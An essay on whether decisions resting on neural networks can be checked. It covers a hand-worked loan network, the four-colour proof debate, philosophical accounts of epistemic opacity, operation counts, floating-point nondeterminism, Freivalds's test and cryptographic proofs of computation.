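# Decisions that rest on neural networks whose steps no person can check

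## What it would mean to check a neural network's steps

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through multiplications, additions and a few simple comparisons. These programs translate text, read medical scans, write computer code and estimate whether borrowers will repay. Nobody writes down the rule that leads from input to output. Engineers choose the general form of the calculation, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers inside it by working through examples. A large network carries out billions of operations for a single output, far more than any person could redo.

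Suppose a bank uses a neural network to forecast how much it would lose on each loan, and rejects an applicant because her forecast is too high. She asks the bank to check the result. An employee could recompute the forecast, try to find out which facts about her most affected it, try to find out whether it is right, or consider whether a bank should refuse people on such grounds at all. He could finish any one of these tasks without starting the others. The reason is easiest to see in a network small enough to work through with a pencil.

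### A network worked by hand

The network takes two inputs, the applicant's monthly income and her existing debts, both in thousands of dollars. She earns 1 and owes 2. The output is the bank's expected loss, again in thousands, and the bank refuses any loan with a forecast above 1.2. (All the figures are invented.)

Between input and output lies a row of intermediate values, a hidden layer. This one has two values. For each of them the program multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers, adds the products, and puts zero in place of any negative sum:

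First hidden value: max(0, 1·1 + 0.5·2) = 2

Second hidden value: max(0, −1·1 + 1·2) = 1

The output is a weighted sum of the hidden values:

Output: 1·2 − 0.5·1 = 1.5

The forecast exceeds 1.2, so the bank refuses. The six fixed numbers (four in the hidden layer, two at the output) are the network's parameters, or weights. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and this one took six multiplications, three additions or subtractions and two comparisons with zero. Without the comparisons, the two layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of income and debts, and the network could not use a separate formula for people who owe more than they earn.

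The weights come from training, which usually starts from random values and corrects them against cases with a known answer. Say the bank's files contain a past borrower with the same income and debts, on whose loan it lost 1. The target is then 1, the network's output is 1.5, and the squared error is (1.5 − 1)² = 0.25. A training step moves each weight in the direction that reduces this error. For an output weight, calculus gives the slope of the error as twice the miss times the hidden value which that weight multiplies: 2·0.5·2 = 2 for the first weight and 2·0.5·1 = 1 for the second. The program multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate (here 0.1), and subtracts the result:

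First output weight: 1 − 0.1·2 = 0.8

Second output weight: −0.5 − 0.1·1 = −0.6

A new forward pass gives 0.8·2 − 0.6·1 = 1.0, which matches the record. The match is exact only because of the numbers chosen for this example; a learning rate of 0.05 would have brought the output only to 1.25. In ordinary training, the program also adjusts the hidden-layer weights by applying the same rule one layer back, works on a small batch of examples at a time, and repeats the step many times. Here, one step on two weights is enough to change the decision, because with a forecast of 1.0 the bank would lend to the applicant it has just refused.

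A reader with a pencil has checked every step of this example, including the training, but the weights still have no stated meaning. The number 0.8 is not the price or the probability of anything. The name "debts in excess of income" fits the formula for the second hidden value, but nobody assigned it that meaning. If the name is right, the weight of −0.6 means that the bank should expect to lose less on a person the further her debts exceed her income, which no lender believes.

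### Four things that "checking" can mean

In the plainest sense, checking a network's steps means confirming its arithmetic. Anyone who repeats the eleven operations with these weights and inputs will get 1.5, and a second computer could confirm it too. The check doesn't show whether the weights are good.

A person can check every operation and still not understand why the network produced its output. With the original weights, if the applicant had owed 3 instead of 2, the hidden values would have been 2.5 and 2, and the output would still have been 1.5. Debts of 1 or 30 also give 1.5. For anyone who owes more than she earns, the two effects of debt on the output cancel, and the forecast is 1.5 times income. An employee who had verified all eleven operations might tell the applicant in good faith that she would have got the loan with half the debts, but he would be wrong, because she would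 have had to owe 0.4 or less.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, draws the same distinction with a thought experiment about computer simulations. His "super-scientist Susan" knows every relevant detail of a huge computation and has checked that each part is correct. She may still be unable to grasp how one step depends on earlier ones, or to work out what would have happened if something had been different. Beisbart counts both abilities as part of understanding, and a list of verified steps does not guarantee either. The training step above shows how much such a list can leave out. For applicants who owe more than they earn, it replaced "1.5 times income" with "1.4 times income minus 0.2 times debts". This corrected the one case on file, but it also made extra debt count in an applicant's favour.

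A third question is whether the output is true. The first forward pass had no arithmetic errors, but its output missed the recorded loss by half. The same weights predict a loss of 2.5 on somebody who earns 2 and owes 1. The bank would therefore expect to lose more on a person with twice the income and half the debts, which is implausible. Specialists in simulation use "verification" for checking whether a program solves its equations correctly and "validation" for checking whether its results match the world. Validation is difficult for a refused loan because the bank never lends the money, so it never learns what it would have lost on this applicant and has to rely on results from other people it judges to be similar.

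Finally, someone may want to know whether the decision is justified. Even a perfect forecast doesn't show why the bank set the threshold at 1.2, whether it may use these facts about the applicant at all, or whether she had a chance to correct them. Conversely, a refusal can be reasonable given the bank's evidence even if the applicant would have repaid the loan in full.

Arguments about neural networks often start from the premise that nobody can redo the arithmetic and conclude that nobody can defend the decisions. Such an argument has to get from the first sense of checking to the fourth, and it needs a reason for each move from one sense to the next. Those reasons may exist, but the number of operations is not one of them.

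### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers took up the problem over a question about maps, long before banks had such networks. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed while colouring a map of English counties that four colours were enough to keep neighbours distinct, and he wondered whether this was always so (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that it is. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) outlines the proof. Appel and Haken assumed that some map needs five colours and took the smallest such map. They drew up a list of arrangements of neighbouring regions, called configurations, at least one of which any such map must contain. They then showed that each configuration on the list is reducible, which means that a map containing it cannot be the smallest that needs five colours. The assumption therefore leads to a contradiction, so no map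 needs five colours.

Alfred Kempe tried to prove the four color theorem in 1879 with four cases, but his proof failed. Appel and Haken needed more than a thousand cases, and only a computer could check them all. Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody can check their proof without one. Fifty years later, the new proof that Quanta Magazine reported on in September 2026 still relies heavily on computers.

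In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He called a proof "surveyable" if, in the wording that Beisbart quotes, it "can be definitively checked by members of the mathematical community", and he had checking by hand in mind. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, traditional proofs are convincing, people can survey them, and they can be written out in a formal language. The four-colour proof is convincing and can be written out formally, but nobody can survey it, because verifying the computer's part would take longer than a lifetime. Mathematicians trust the machine instead, and that trust rests on experience of hardware and programs. On this argument, the theorem is the first that mathematicians know partly by something like experiment, which opens mathematics to the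 kind of error that experiments allow.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with its verification. He argued that a good mathematician's argument does not become a proof in some new sense when someone cannot follow it, and that the same holds when no mathematician can follow a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker denied that relying on experience was new, since a person who calculates on paper also relies on experience of how seldom such calculations go wrong. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem rests partly on empirical grounds, but held that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a human's. Appel recalled that at an early presentation of the result, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation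 was.

Teller's objection seems right about the word "proof". The thousand cases are still too many for anyone to check by hand, but the objection undercuts the step from "nobody can survey this" to "this is less certain". As Secco and Pereira point out, Tymoczko sometimes uses "survey" to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean going through it line by line. The line-by-line sense is close to confirming the arithmetic. The other is closer to understanding, and may be what people missed most. Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, thought that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. In his view, mathematicians already knew that it was true but still wanted to understand why. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness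 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge.

### Humphreys on epistemic opacity

Computer simulations brought the same difficulty into the natural sciences, and on a larger scale. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, supplied the two definitions from which the later debate starts:

- A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it.
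- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if, given the nature of that person, it is impossible for him or her to know every such element.

People can often remove ordinary opacity with little effort. The loan network is opaque to an employee who has never looked at its weights, but ten minutes of working through it with a pencil is enough to fix that. No amount of effort removes essential opacity. In a 2004 book, Humphreys used a single term for both kinds and applied it to simulations because, in a passage that Beisbart quotes, "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". The later paper separates the two and attributes essential opacity to most processes in computational science. Humphreys writes that their computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them.

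This definition depends heavily on the words "in practice." Humphreys regards it as fantasy to appeal to a person with unlimited time who could redo any finite calculation, at least when the question is what actual scientists can know. A weather forecast, for example, is useless if it arrives after the weather. He lets the meaning of an "epistemically relevant" element depend on the kind of process, and other philosophers have disputed whether the definition is clear enough to use.

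A calculation can be too long for one person to carry out and still be checkable, provided that somebody knows what each part is for and can check the parts that matter. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony had huge mathematical tables calculated by dividing the work among many human computers, each of whom needed to understand only their own step. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser observes that the whole was not opaque, at least in principle, to the mathematician in charge, who could check any step. Charles Babbage modeled his calculating engine on this arrangement.

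Language models, the neural networks that read and write text, do not currently meet this condition. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) notes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output while the model produces it, and doubts that they could always do so afterwards. He holds that opacity depends on who has to make the decision or answer for it, and on how much time that person has. On this reading, a network is opaque to a loan officer who must answer an applicant today, even if specialists could decode a record of its steps in a month. Kenny Easwaran objected in a comment on the essay that relying on human experts involves much the same opacity, and Schliesser agreed. The loan officer cannot list the steps of her own judgement either. So opacity alone cannot make a network's output worse than a person's.

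A trained network is harder to follow in one respect than the simulations Humphreys had in mind. Beisbart distinguishes three levels at which one can explain a simulation's outcome: the physics of the hardware, the computations, and the modelled world that the computations represent. A person cannot follow the first two. The third is often manageable, because scientists wrote the model's equations and know that a certain number stands for, say, the temperature of the ocean. In the loan network, the bank chose what the inputs and output stand for, but training set the weights that produce the values in between and did not label those values. Anyone who wants an explanation at the third level has to discover it by experimenting on the finished network.

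### Three claims and the evidence for them

The worry about decisions that rest on such networks combines three claims: people cannot check the steps, more and more decisions depend on the outputs, and accountability suffers as a result. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A bank could use the six-weight network above, which anyone can check, and still have no one who answers for its refusals. Or it could rely on a network that nobody understands and name an officer who must justify every refusal on independent grounds.

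Calculation is the most useful way to test the claim that no person can check a network's steps. Counting the operations behind one output and comparing the total with what a person can do in a lifetime shows whether anybody could redo the arithmetic by hand, but not whether anybody could understand the output, since people understand many things without retracing each part. Experiments on the networks can help answer that second question, although failure to find an explanation with today's methods is weak evidence that none exists. Deciding whether people need the steps to trust a result requires philosophical argument, together with records of how often the results are right.

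Claims about dependence on neural networks are claims about people and institutions. Surveys and administrative records can show how many organisations use AI and for what, but an organisation can use AI without depending on it. Here, a bank depends on its network if its staff would not or could not reach the decision without it. Experiments that give people wrong outputs show how often they notice the errors, but a caseworker at the end of a long day may behave differently from someone doing a researcher's chosen task in a laboratory.

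The accountability claim draws on the widest mix of evidence. Case reports can show that somebody acted on a faulty result, what harm followed and who answered for it. They cannot show how often this happens, because the cases that reach courts and newspapers are not a representative sample. Statutes and judgments set out who must answer for the harm, which may differ from who does in practice. If everyone involved did what could reasonably be expected of them, deciding whether anyone is responsible at all requires a philosophical argument about when blame is justified.

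## How many steps there are, and what machines can check instead

The loan network needed eleven operations for one forecast, and a language model's operations are almost as easy to count. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token takes one forward pass. During that pass, every weight in use costs about one multiplication and one addition, so engineers estimate two operations per parameter per token. For the six weights of the loan network the rule gives twelve operations instead of eleven. (It counts three additions too many and leaves out the two comparisons.)

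### Counting by hand

Large models often use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. The French company Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 in early October 2026 and released it for download at the end of that month. The model has about a trillion parameters. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it contains 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts, and runs only four of them at each step, together with one shared expert. When the preview came out, Gerke, in *Large 4*, put the number of active parameters at 49 billion. Mistral's model card, published with the weights, lists about 52 billion.

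With the lower figure, each token takes about 98 billion operations. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 3,100 years for a single token, and the higher figure would add roughly 200 years. If all 8 billion people on Earth shared the work, they would finish a token in about 12 seconds. An answer of 500 tokens would take one person a million and a half years, and everyone together an hour and 42 minutes.

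These figures overstate how fast people could do the calculations. Few people can multiply two multi-digit numbers in a second, and 8 billion people could not all work at the same time, since each layer of the network depends on the results of the layer before it.

The rule also leaves out part of the calculation. In a step called attention, a language model compares the current token with each earlier token and mixes in information from those that seem relevant. This work grows with the length of the text, whatever the number of parameters. If a layer represents each token by a list of d numbers, the comparison with one earlier token takes about 2d operations, and mixing in its information takes another 2d. In an invented model with 60 layers and d = 6,000, each earlier token therefore adds 4 · 6,000 · 60 = 1.44 million operations. After 1,000 tokens, attention adds less than 2% to the 98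 billion, but at around 68,000 tokens it takes as many operations as everything else together. At a million tokens, the most that Mistral Large 4 can take into account, it would take about fifteen times as many. Designers have found ways to reduce this work, so the true figure for a given model may be far lower.

Training takes far more work, because the program processes a huge number of tokens and, for each one, also works backwards through the network to find the slopes. That brings the usual estimate to six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, lists the training of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If 8 billion people each did one operation a second, they would need about 2 billion years to finish.

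These estimates are rough. Epoch AI can multiply the numbers of parameters and training tokens when both are known. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had to work from a remark by the developer, Anthropic, about the cost of training, and its range runs from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, a factor of nine. But even if the figure for Grok 4 were ten times too high, humanity would still need 200 million years. The figure for the largest run is more likely to be out of date than too high, since Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

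### Why spot checks do not close the gap

Auditors of company accounts don't look at every invoice, and one might hope to treat a network's steps in the same way. Suppose that a share f of the steps is wrong and that an auditor checks k steps, picked at random. Each check misses the errors with probability 1 − f, and all k checks miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

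1 − (1 − f)^k

If one step in a hundred is wrong, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding an error, and they take five minutes at one check a second. If one step in a million is wrong, the same chance requires about 3 million checks, or five weeks without a break. If only one of the 98 billion steps is wrong, an auditor who checks some 7 million steps in a full working year has about one chance in 14,000 of finding it.

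So sampling works well against widespread errors but rarely catches an isolated one, which can be enough to change the decision. In the loan network, a misplaced decimal point that turns 0.5·2 into 0.1 lowers the first hidden value from 2 to 1.1 and the forecast from 1.5 to 0.6, so the bank lends. Someone who wants to falsify an answer can do it by changing only the last step.

### Running the calculation again

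A second computer can redo all 98 billion operations in well under a second. Even with the same weights and the same input, its output often differs from the first computer's because computers round numbers as they calculate. A difference is therefore not necessarily a sign of error or fraud.

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and records separately how large the number is. With three digits, for instance, 1,230 plus 23.4 gives 1,250, because there is no room for the remaining 3.4. What gets lost depends on the order of the additions. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps more digits than this, but it gives the following results, where 1e20 stands for a 1 with twenty zeros:

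(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is too small to change the huge number, so it is lost before the computer subtracts. In the second line, the huge numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. Both examples come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. The company's engineers also added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

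According to Thinking Machines, the common explanation for why a computer would add the same numbers in a different order the second time is incomplete. Many engineers blame the graphics processors on which language models run. These chips do thousands of calculations at once, and if each partial result is added to the sum as soon as it is ready, the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. But when the company's engineers multiplied the same two tables of numbers a thousand times on such a chip, they got exactly the same result each time, and the forward pass of a typical language model contains no operation in which the order is left to chance.

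They attribute this to server load. A company that offers a language model processes many users' requests together in batches, which are larger when more people are using the service. The software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip busy. If a user sends the same question twice, the model may therefore calculate its answer slightly differently each time, depending on how many other people are using the service.

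To see how much this matters, the engineers sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", a thousand times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They set the model to choose the most probable token at each step, which removes the deliberate randomness that makes chatbots vary their answers. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, still came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". When two continuations are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

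The engineers fixed this by rewriting the software to add up each sum in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all thousand answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, the standard software took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests. The first version of the new software took 55 seconds, which the engineers then reduced to 42.

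The 80 versions came from one prompt to one large model. They show that a failed re-run doesn't prove wrongdoing, but not how much answers vary in general. The remedy works only on the same type of chip and the same version of the software, because others may still round differently. To get an exact match, an auditor needs the same weights, input, chips and software, and the same random numbers if the model chose its words partly by chance.

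An auditor without all this could feed the original answer back into the model and check whether each token was at or near the top of the model's ranking. That would expose an operator who had secretly used a much weaker model. The operator would still have some room to cheat by choosing among tokens that are close in probability. If the choice was between "Queens" and "New York City", the auditor could not distinguish a rounding difference from a deliberate choice at any tolerance.

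### Checking a product without redoing it

Re-running a calculation takes as much computation as doing it the first time. A machine can check matrix products, which make up most of a forward pass, with much less computation. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two of them means combining each row of the first with each column of the second. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a product without repeating the multiplication.

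Let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]], where the inner brackets hold the rows. Suppose a computer reports that their product is C = [[4, 4], [10, 9]]. (The last entry is wrong, and should be 8.) The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, say (1, 1), and multiplies it first by B and then by A:

B times (1, 1) = (2, 3)

A times (2, 3) = (8, 18)

She then multiplies the reported product by the same list:

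C times (1, 1) = (8, 19)

If C were the true product, the two results would agree for every list. They differ in the second entry, so C is wrong. With the list (1, 0), she would have missed the error. B times (1, 0) is (2, 1), A times (2, 1) is (4, 10), and C times (1, 0) is also (4, 10), because the column that contains the mistake is multiplied by zero.

A random list exposes a false product with a probability of at least one half, however large the matrices are and however few entries are wrong. This is because, for any wrong entry, all the possible lists form pairs that differ only in the position belonging to that entry's column. Switching this position from 0 to 1 changes the two results by different amounts, so they can't agree for both lists, and at least one list in every pair exposes the error. After twenty independent rounds, the chance of missing it is less than one in a million.

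An auditor who spot-checks individual entries is very unlikely to find a single wrong one among millions, whereas each round of Freivalds's test covers all the entries at once. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns each, the multiplication takes about 2 trillion operations, and twenty rounds of the test take about 12 billion, or 0.6% of that. A person doing one operation a second would still need about 19 years for a single round, so this check, too, requires a machine.

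The test also requires exact arithmetic, because floating-point rounding can make an honestly calculated product fail. One can allow a small tolerance, which also lets small falsifications through, or convert the network to whole numbers, which changes its outputs slightly.

### Proofs of a calculation, and records of training

The checks described so far require access to the weights, which most companies that sell access to their best models keep secret. Cryptographers have worked out how to check a calculation without seeing everything that goes into it. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters computed from the weights so that nobody can later find different weights that match it. With each output, the operator supplies a proof that a forward pass with the committed weights produces that output from the user's input. The user's computer can check the proof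 with far less computation than rerunning the model would take, and the user learns nothing about the weights beyond what the output reveals.

These proofs extend the idea behind Freivalds's test. The operator translates the whole forward pass into equations between whole numbers, and the proof shows that random combinations of these equations hold. The random numbers must come after the operator has fixed its claims, because an operator who knew in advance that the checker would use (1, 0) could hide any error in the second column. In many schemes, the operator derives the random numbers from its own earlier messages, using a scrambling function whose results nobody can predict or control.

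The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes many times as much computation as the forward pass. Multiplications and additions translate easily into equations, but comparisons with zero and the exponential functions in attention are harder to translate, so the operator has to replace them with lookup tables or approximations. The extra computation grows with the size of the model, so it is greatest for the large models that people are least able to check in any other way.

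A full proof of training would have to cover about 5 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 98 billion. Keeping records is an alternative that takes less computation. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and notes which examples the program used and in what order. An auditor picks an interval, repeats its training steps from the saved weights, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

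The formula for spot checks applies here too. Suppose the record of a run has 10,000 intervals and the auditor repeats 100 of them, which takes 1% of the original computation. If the developer falsified one interval in a hundred, the auditor has a 63% chance of catching at least one. If the developer falsified only one interval in the whole record, the chance is 1%. One interval can matter a good deal, because in the loan network a single training step on two weights reversed the bank's decision.

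Rounding differences can also disrupt training. Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which one program runs the model to produce answers and another adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers are. The two programs normally round differently. In a run without a correction for this difference, the model's scores collapsed partway through. When the engineers made the arithmetic identical in both programs, training went smoothly without a correction. Repeating a run may therefore require a record of details as small as the order of additions.

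### Limits of what digital computers can guarantee

All these methods rely on a digital computer being able to do the calculation. Some mathematicians have proved that it cannot for certain problems in deep learning (the training and use of networks with many layers). These results do not prove that nobody will ever be able to verify a neural network, although they can sound that way.

In *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2024), Boche, Fono and Kutyniok ask when a digital computer can meet legal demands for transparency. They model the computer as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. It cannot store most real numbers exactly, because their digits never end, so it works with better and better approximations. A function is computable if the machine can approximate its values to any desired accuracy.

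By this standard, running a finished network is not a problem, because a network is computable whenever the simple function between its layers is, and the comparison with zero is computable. The difficulty is finding a network that solves a given problem. The paper's example is reconstructing an image from too few measurements, as in a medical scanner. For two standard mathematical versions of this task, at certain settings, no Turing machine can solve every case. The proof takes a set of whole numbers for which a machine can confirm every member but cannot, in general, recognise the numbers that don't belong. It encodes membership in this set as reconstruction problems, so a program that solved all of those problems would also decide which numbers belong, which is impossible.

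Boche and colleagues call a program transparent if its result depends only on the input and not on which approximation of it the machine receives. For problems that are not computable, no transparent program gives the right answer in every case. A refused applicant would mean something very different by transparency, since a network with a trillion parameters can satisfy this definition while nobody understands any of its outputs. Boche and colleagues treat their definition as a minimum requirement. They also prove that an idealised analog machine, which handles real numbers exactly, could solve one of the two tasks when it involves only real numbers, but it is unclear whether anyone could build one. They grant that AI systems may come into use without these guarantees if they do better than people on average, and that human intelligence would presumably not meet the standard either. The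 same three mathematicians had cautioned in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022) that their results applied only to reconstruction problems of this kind and did not call the power of deep learning into question.

A related result concerns rules like the bank's, which refuses any loan with a forecast above 1.2. Suppose the forecast can be any real number and the machine receives it digit by digit. If the digits run 1.2, 1.20, 1.200 and so on, the machine can never rule out that a later digit will push the forecast over the threshold, so no program can decide every case correctly. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) proves this for every sorting task in which two categories come arbitrarily close. The problem can disappear when there is a gap between the categories. If one lies between 0 and 1 and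 the other between 2 and 3, the machine only has to compare each input with 1.5.

Boche and colleagues show that when no program can solve a problem, any program that attempts it will fail on some inputs, and no second program can flag all of those inputs for a person to handle. They also prove that for every training procedure there is some network it cannot recover exactly, whatever examples of that network's behaviour it is given. A procedure that always works does exist if a small error on the training examples is acceptable, but it is a theoretical construction that would be far too slow to use in practice.

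Most of these limits disappear when numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do in every real computer. A bank that counts in cents and lends up to some maximum has finitely many possible forecasts, so it could in principle list the correct decision for each one in a table, and a program could look it up. But when the original problem involves continuous quantities and isn't computable, no program can determine in general where the rounded version stays close to it. The theorems therefore limit what anyone can guarantee about how well a digital calculation matches a continuous problem, but they don't prevent a machine from confirming that another machine did the digital calculation as stated.

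For the woman the bank refused, such a confirmation would satisfy only the first of the four meanings of checking. The bank could supply valid proofs for both its forecast of 1.5 and the 1.0 that the network gave after the training step, and she could not tell from them which forecast, if either, is right about her loan.

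## Whether a result can be trusted when nobody can follow the steps

The refused applicant may have a valid proof that the bank computed her forecast correctly and still have no reason to believe the forecast. If she had no proof but knew that the bank's forecasts came close to the real loss for 99 of the last 100 borrowers in her position, she would have a reason to believe hers, even though she couldn't name any of the steps behind it. Philosophers disagree about how far a track record like this can substitute for following the steps.

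### What is missing when nobody can follow the steps

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) treat a computation as an argument, with the inputs as premises, the operations as steps and the output as conclusion. They call a process opaque to a person if she can neither access nor survey all the steps of this justification. A computer may discard its intermediate values before anyone can read them, and even someone with a full printout may lack the time to check it. What counts as a step depends on what the person already knows. An engineer who understands the circuit that adds two digits may take its results as given, so a short program that prints a greeting is not opaque to her.

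The definition can be used to argue for scepticism. If people are justified in believing a result only when they can survey its justification, and nobody can survey the computations of modern science, then nobody is justified in believing their results. Durán and Formanek accept that the computations are opaque, but deny that people must be able to survey a result's justification to be justified in believing it.

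Beisbart replies that their definition renames a familiar difficulty. Engineers have long known that they cannot check by hand whether a simulation solves its equations, so they test the program on problems with known solutions. He also finds the definition too narrow. In his example, a scientist named Susan has checked every calculation, so nothing remains for her to survey, yet she may still be unable to say why the result arose or what would have changed it.

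Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and to understand why it produces its results. His example is HadCM3, a British climate model that predicted a 0.44-metre rise in average sea level between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can know why the model gave this figure if she knows its starting state and equations and has good evidence that the program solves those equations. To understand why, she would also have to say how the figure would change if the modellers had described clouds differently, which is extremely hard to work out. An applicant who asks what she would have to change to get the loan wants this kind of understanding.

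Comparing a figure with the world does not provide such understanding. But a person can have excellent evidence that a figure is right without any idea where it came from, so Beisbart's objections do not settle the sceptical argument. They do show that someone who believes the figure anyway lacks this understanding.

### Which property makes a network opaque

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why it gives a particular output for a particular input, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its training data led to its parameters. He then examines which of five proposed causes explain each kind: networks are large, they work with continuous values, they are nonlinear (because of steps like the comparison with zero), their parameters have no assigned meaning, and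 training adjusts those parameters a few examples at a time.

His test is to take a model that everyone can follow, add one property, and see whether people can still follow it. Removing a property from a network would be less informative, because other properties could still make the network hard to follow.

Three of the five are harmless by themselves. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, and a small one can be nonlinear and still easy to follow, such as one that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. Some simple methods classify a text by multiplying probabilities, which are continuous, and people can do this by hand. As for parameters without a meaning, Søgaard compares the values in a hidden layer to mass, which combines volume and density without confusing people.

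Size alone is enough for inference-opacity, but not for training-opacity. If a favourable film review of 50 words contains four positive words and two negative ones, "these four outweigh those two" explains the verdict well enough. As reviews get longer, they contain more relevant words than anyone can keep in mind, even though the method hasn't changed. But every parameter in this simple method is still a frequency that one can compute from the training texts, however many parameters there are.

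Training-opacity comes from the order of the examples, as the loan network shows. Suppose the bank's files contain the borrower on whom it lost 1 and a second borrower, who earned 1 and owed nothing, on whom it lost 2. The program starts from the original weights and takes one training step on each borrower, again adjusting only the two output weights.

First borrower, then second: weights 1.04 and −0.6, forecast for the applicant 1.48

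Second borrower, then first: weights 0.84 and −0.68, forecast for the applicant 1.0

The bank refuses her in the first case and lends to her in the second, on the same two files. Someone who later finds the weights 1.04 and −0.6 cannot retrace how they came about unless the bank recorded the order. Søgaard concludes that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque when nobody has kept that record. (He exempts procedures that provably arrive at the same model in any order.)

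He also proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque. His evidence is that he found no counterexample in the literature, and he doesn't claim to have proved it. The loan network fits the hypothesis, since the employee who wrongly told the applicant to halve her debts could have found his mistake with a line of algebra.

Small programs outside machine learning fit the hypothesis less well. One such program halves a whole number if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and then repeats the rule on the result. It takes 26 down to 1 in ten steps, but 27 climbs to 9,232 and needs 111 steps to reach 1, and nobody could say why by inspecting the rule. Beisbart makes a similar point about Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off and produce patterns that are very hard to explain. The hypothesis can accommodate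 these cases if the length of the calculation counts as part of the model's size, but then it comes close to the claim that people can follow whatever is short enough to follow.

Size alone does not always prevent a person from following how a model reached a result. A decision tree with a million endpoints can reach any of them with twenty questions, so an expert could read off the reason for a single output even though she could never take in the whole tree. The difficulty seems to depend on how many parts contribute to one output and how much they affect each other. By that measure, a model like Mistral Large 4 is still very hard to follow, because it uses around 50 billion parameters for each token.

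### At which level a network is open to view

Someone with access to a network's weights can, in one sense, see everything in it. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency that help specify that sense. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

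Each can exist without the others. Cosmologists knew exactly which function they wanted to compute, but when they ran it through two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had overlooked. Scientists who fly telescopes on balloons can have flawless code and still get corrupted data, because cosmic rays flip bits in the computer's memory.

A person with the weights and the input could trace every value in a small network from layer to layer, so Creel grants that one can, in a sense, know how the code produces the output. The network still lacks functional transparency. Engineers know the training algorithm because they wrote it, but they do not know the algorithm that training produced, if "algorithm" means a rule that a person could state and use to predict the next output without tracing every step. Anyone can in principle record the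 details of a run, but few operators would think to record how many other people were using the server at the time, which is what the 80 versions of one answer about Richard Feynman depended on.

Creel's division also shows that someone with a complete view of the weights would still need to know how the data were collected. Courts in the United States have used computed scores for the risk that a defendant will offend again, and these scores often draw on the number of earlier arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more often than others for the same conduct, the scores will reflect that difference. An expert who examines only the algorithm and the code will find nothing wrong.

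### Trust that rests on a record

Creel thinks that scientists and citizens are right to want transparency, partly because it helps them find errors. Durán and Formanek think that people can do without much of it. They start from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. According to this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. By analogy, the next cup of espresso is likelier to be good after a good cup from a reliable machine than after a lucky one from a bad machine.

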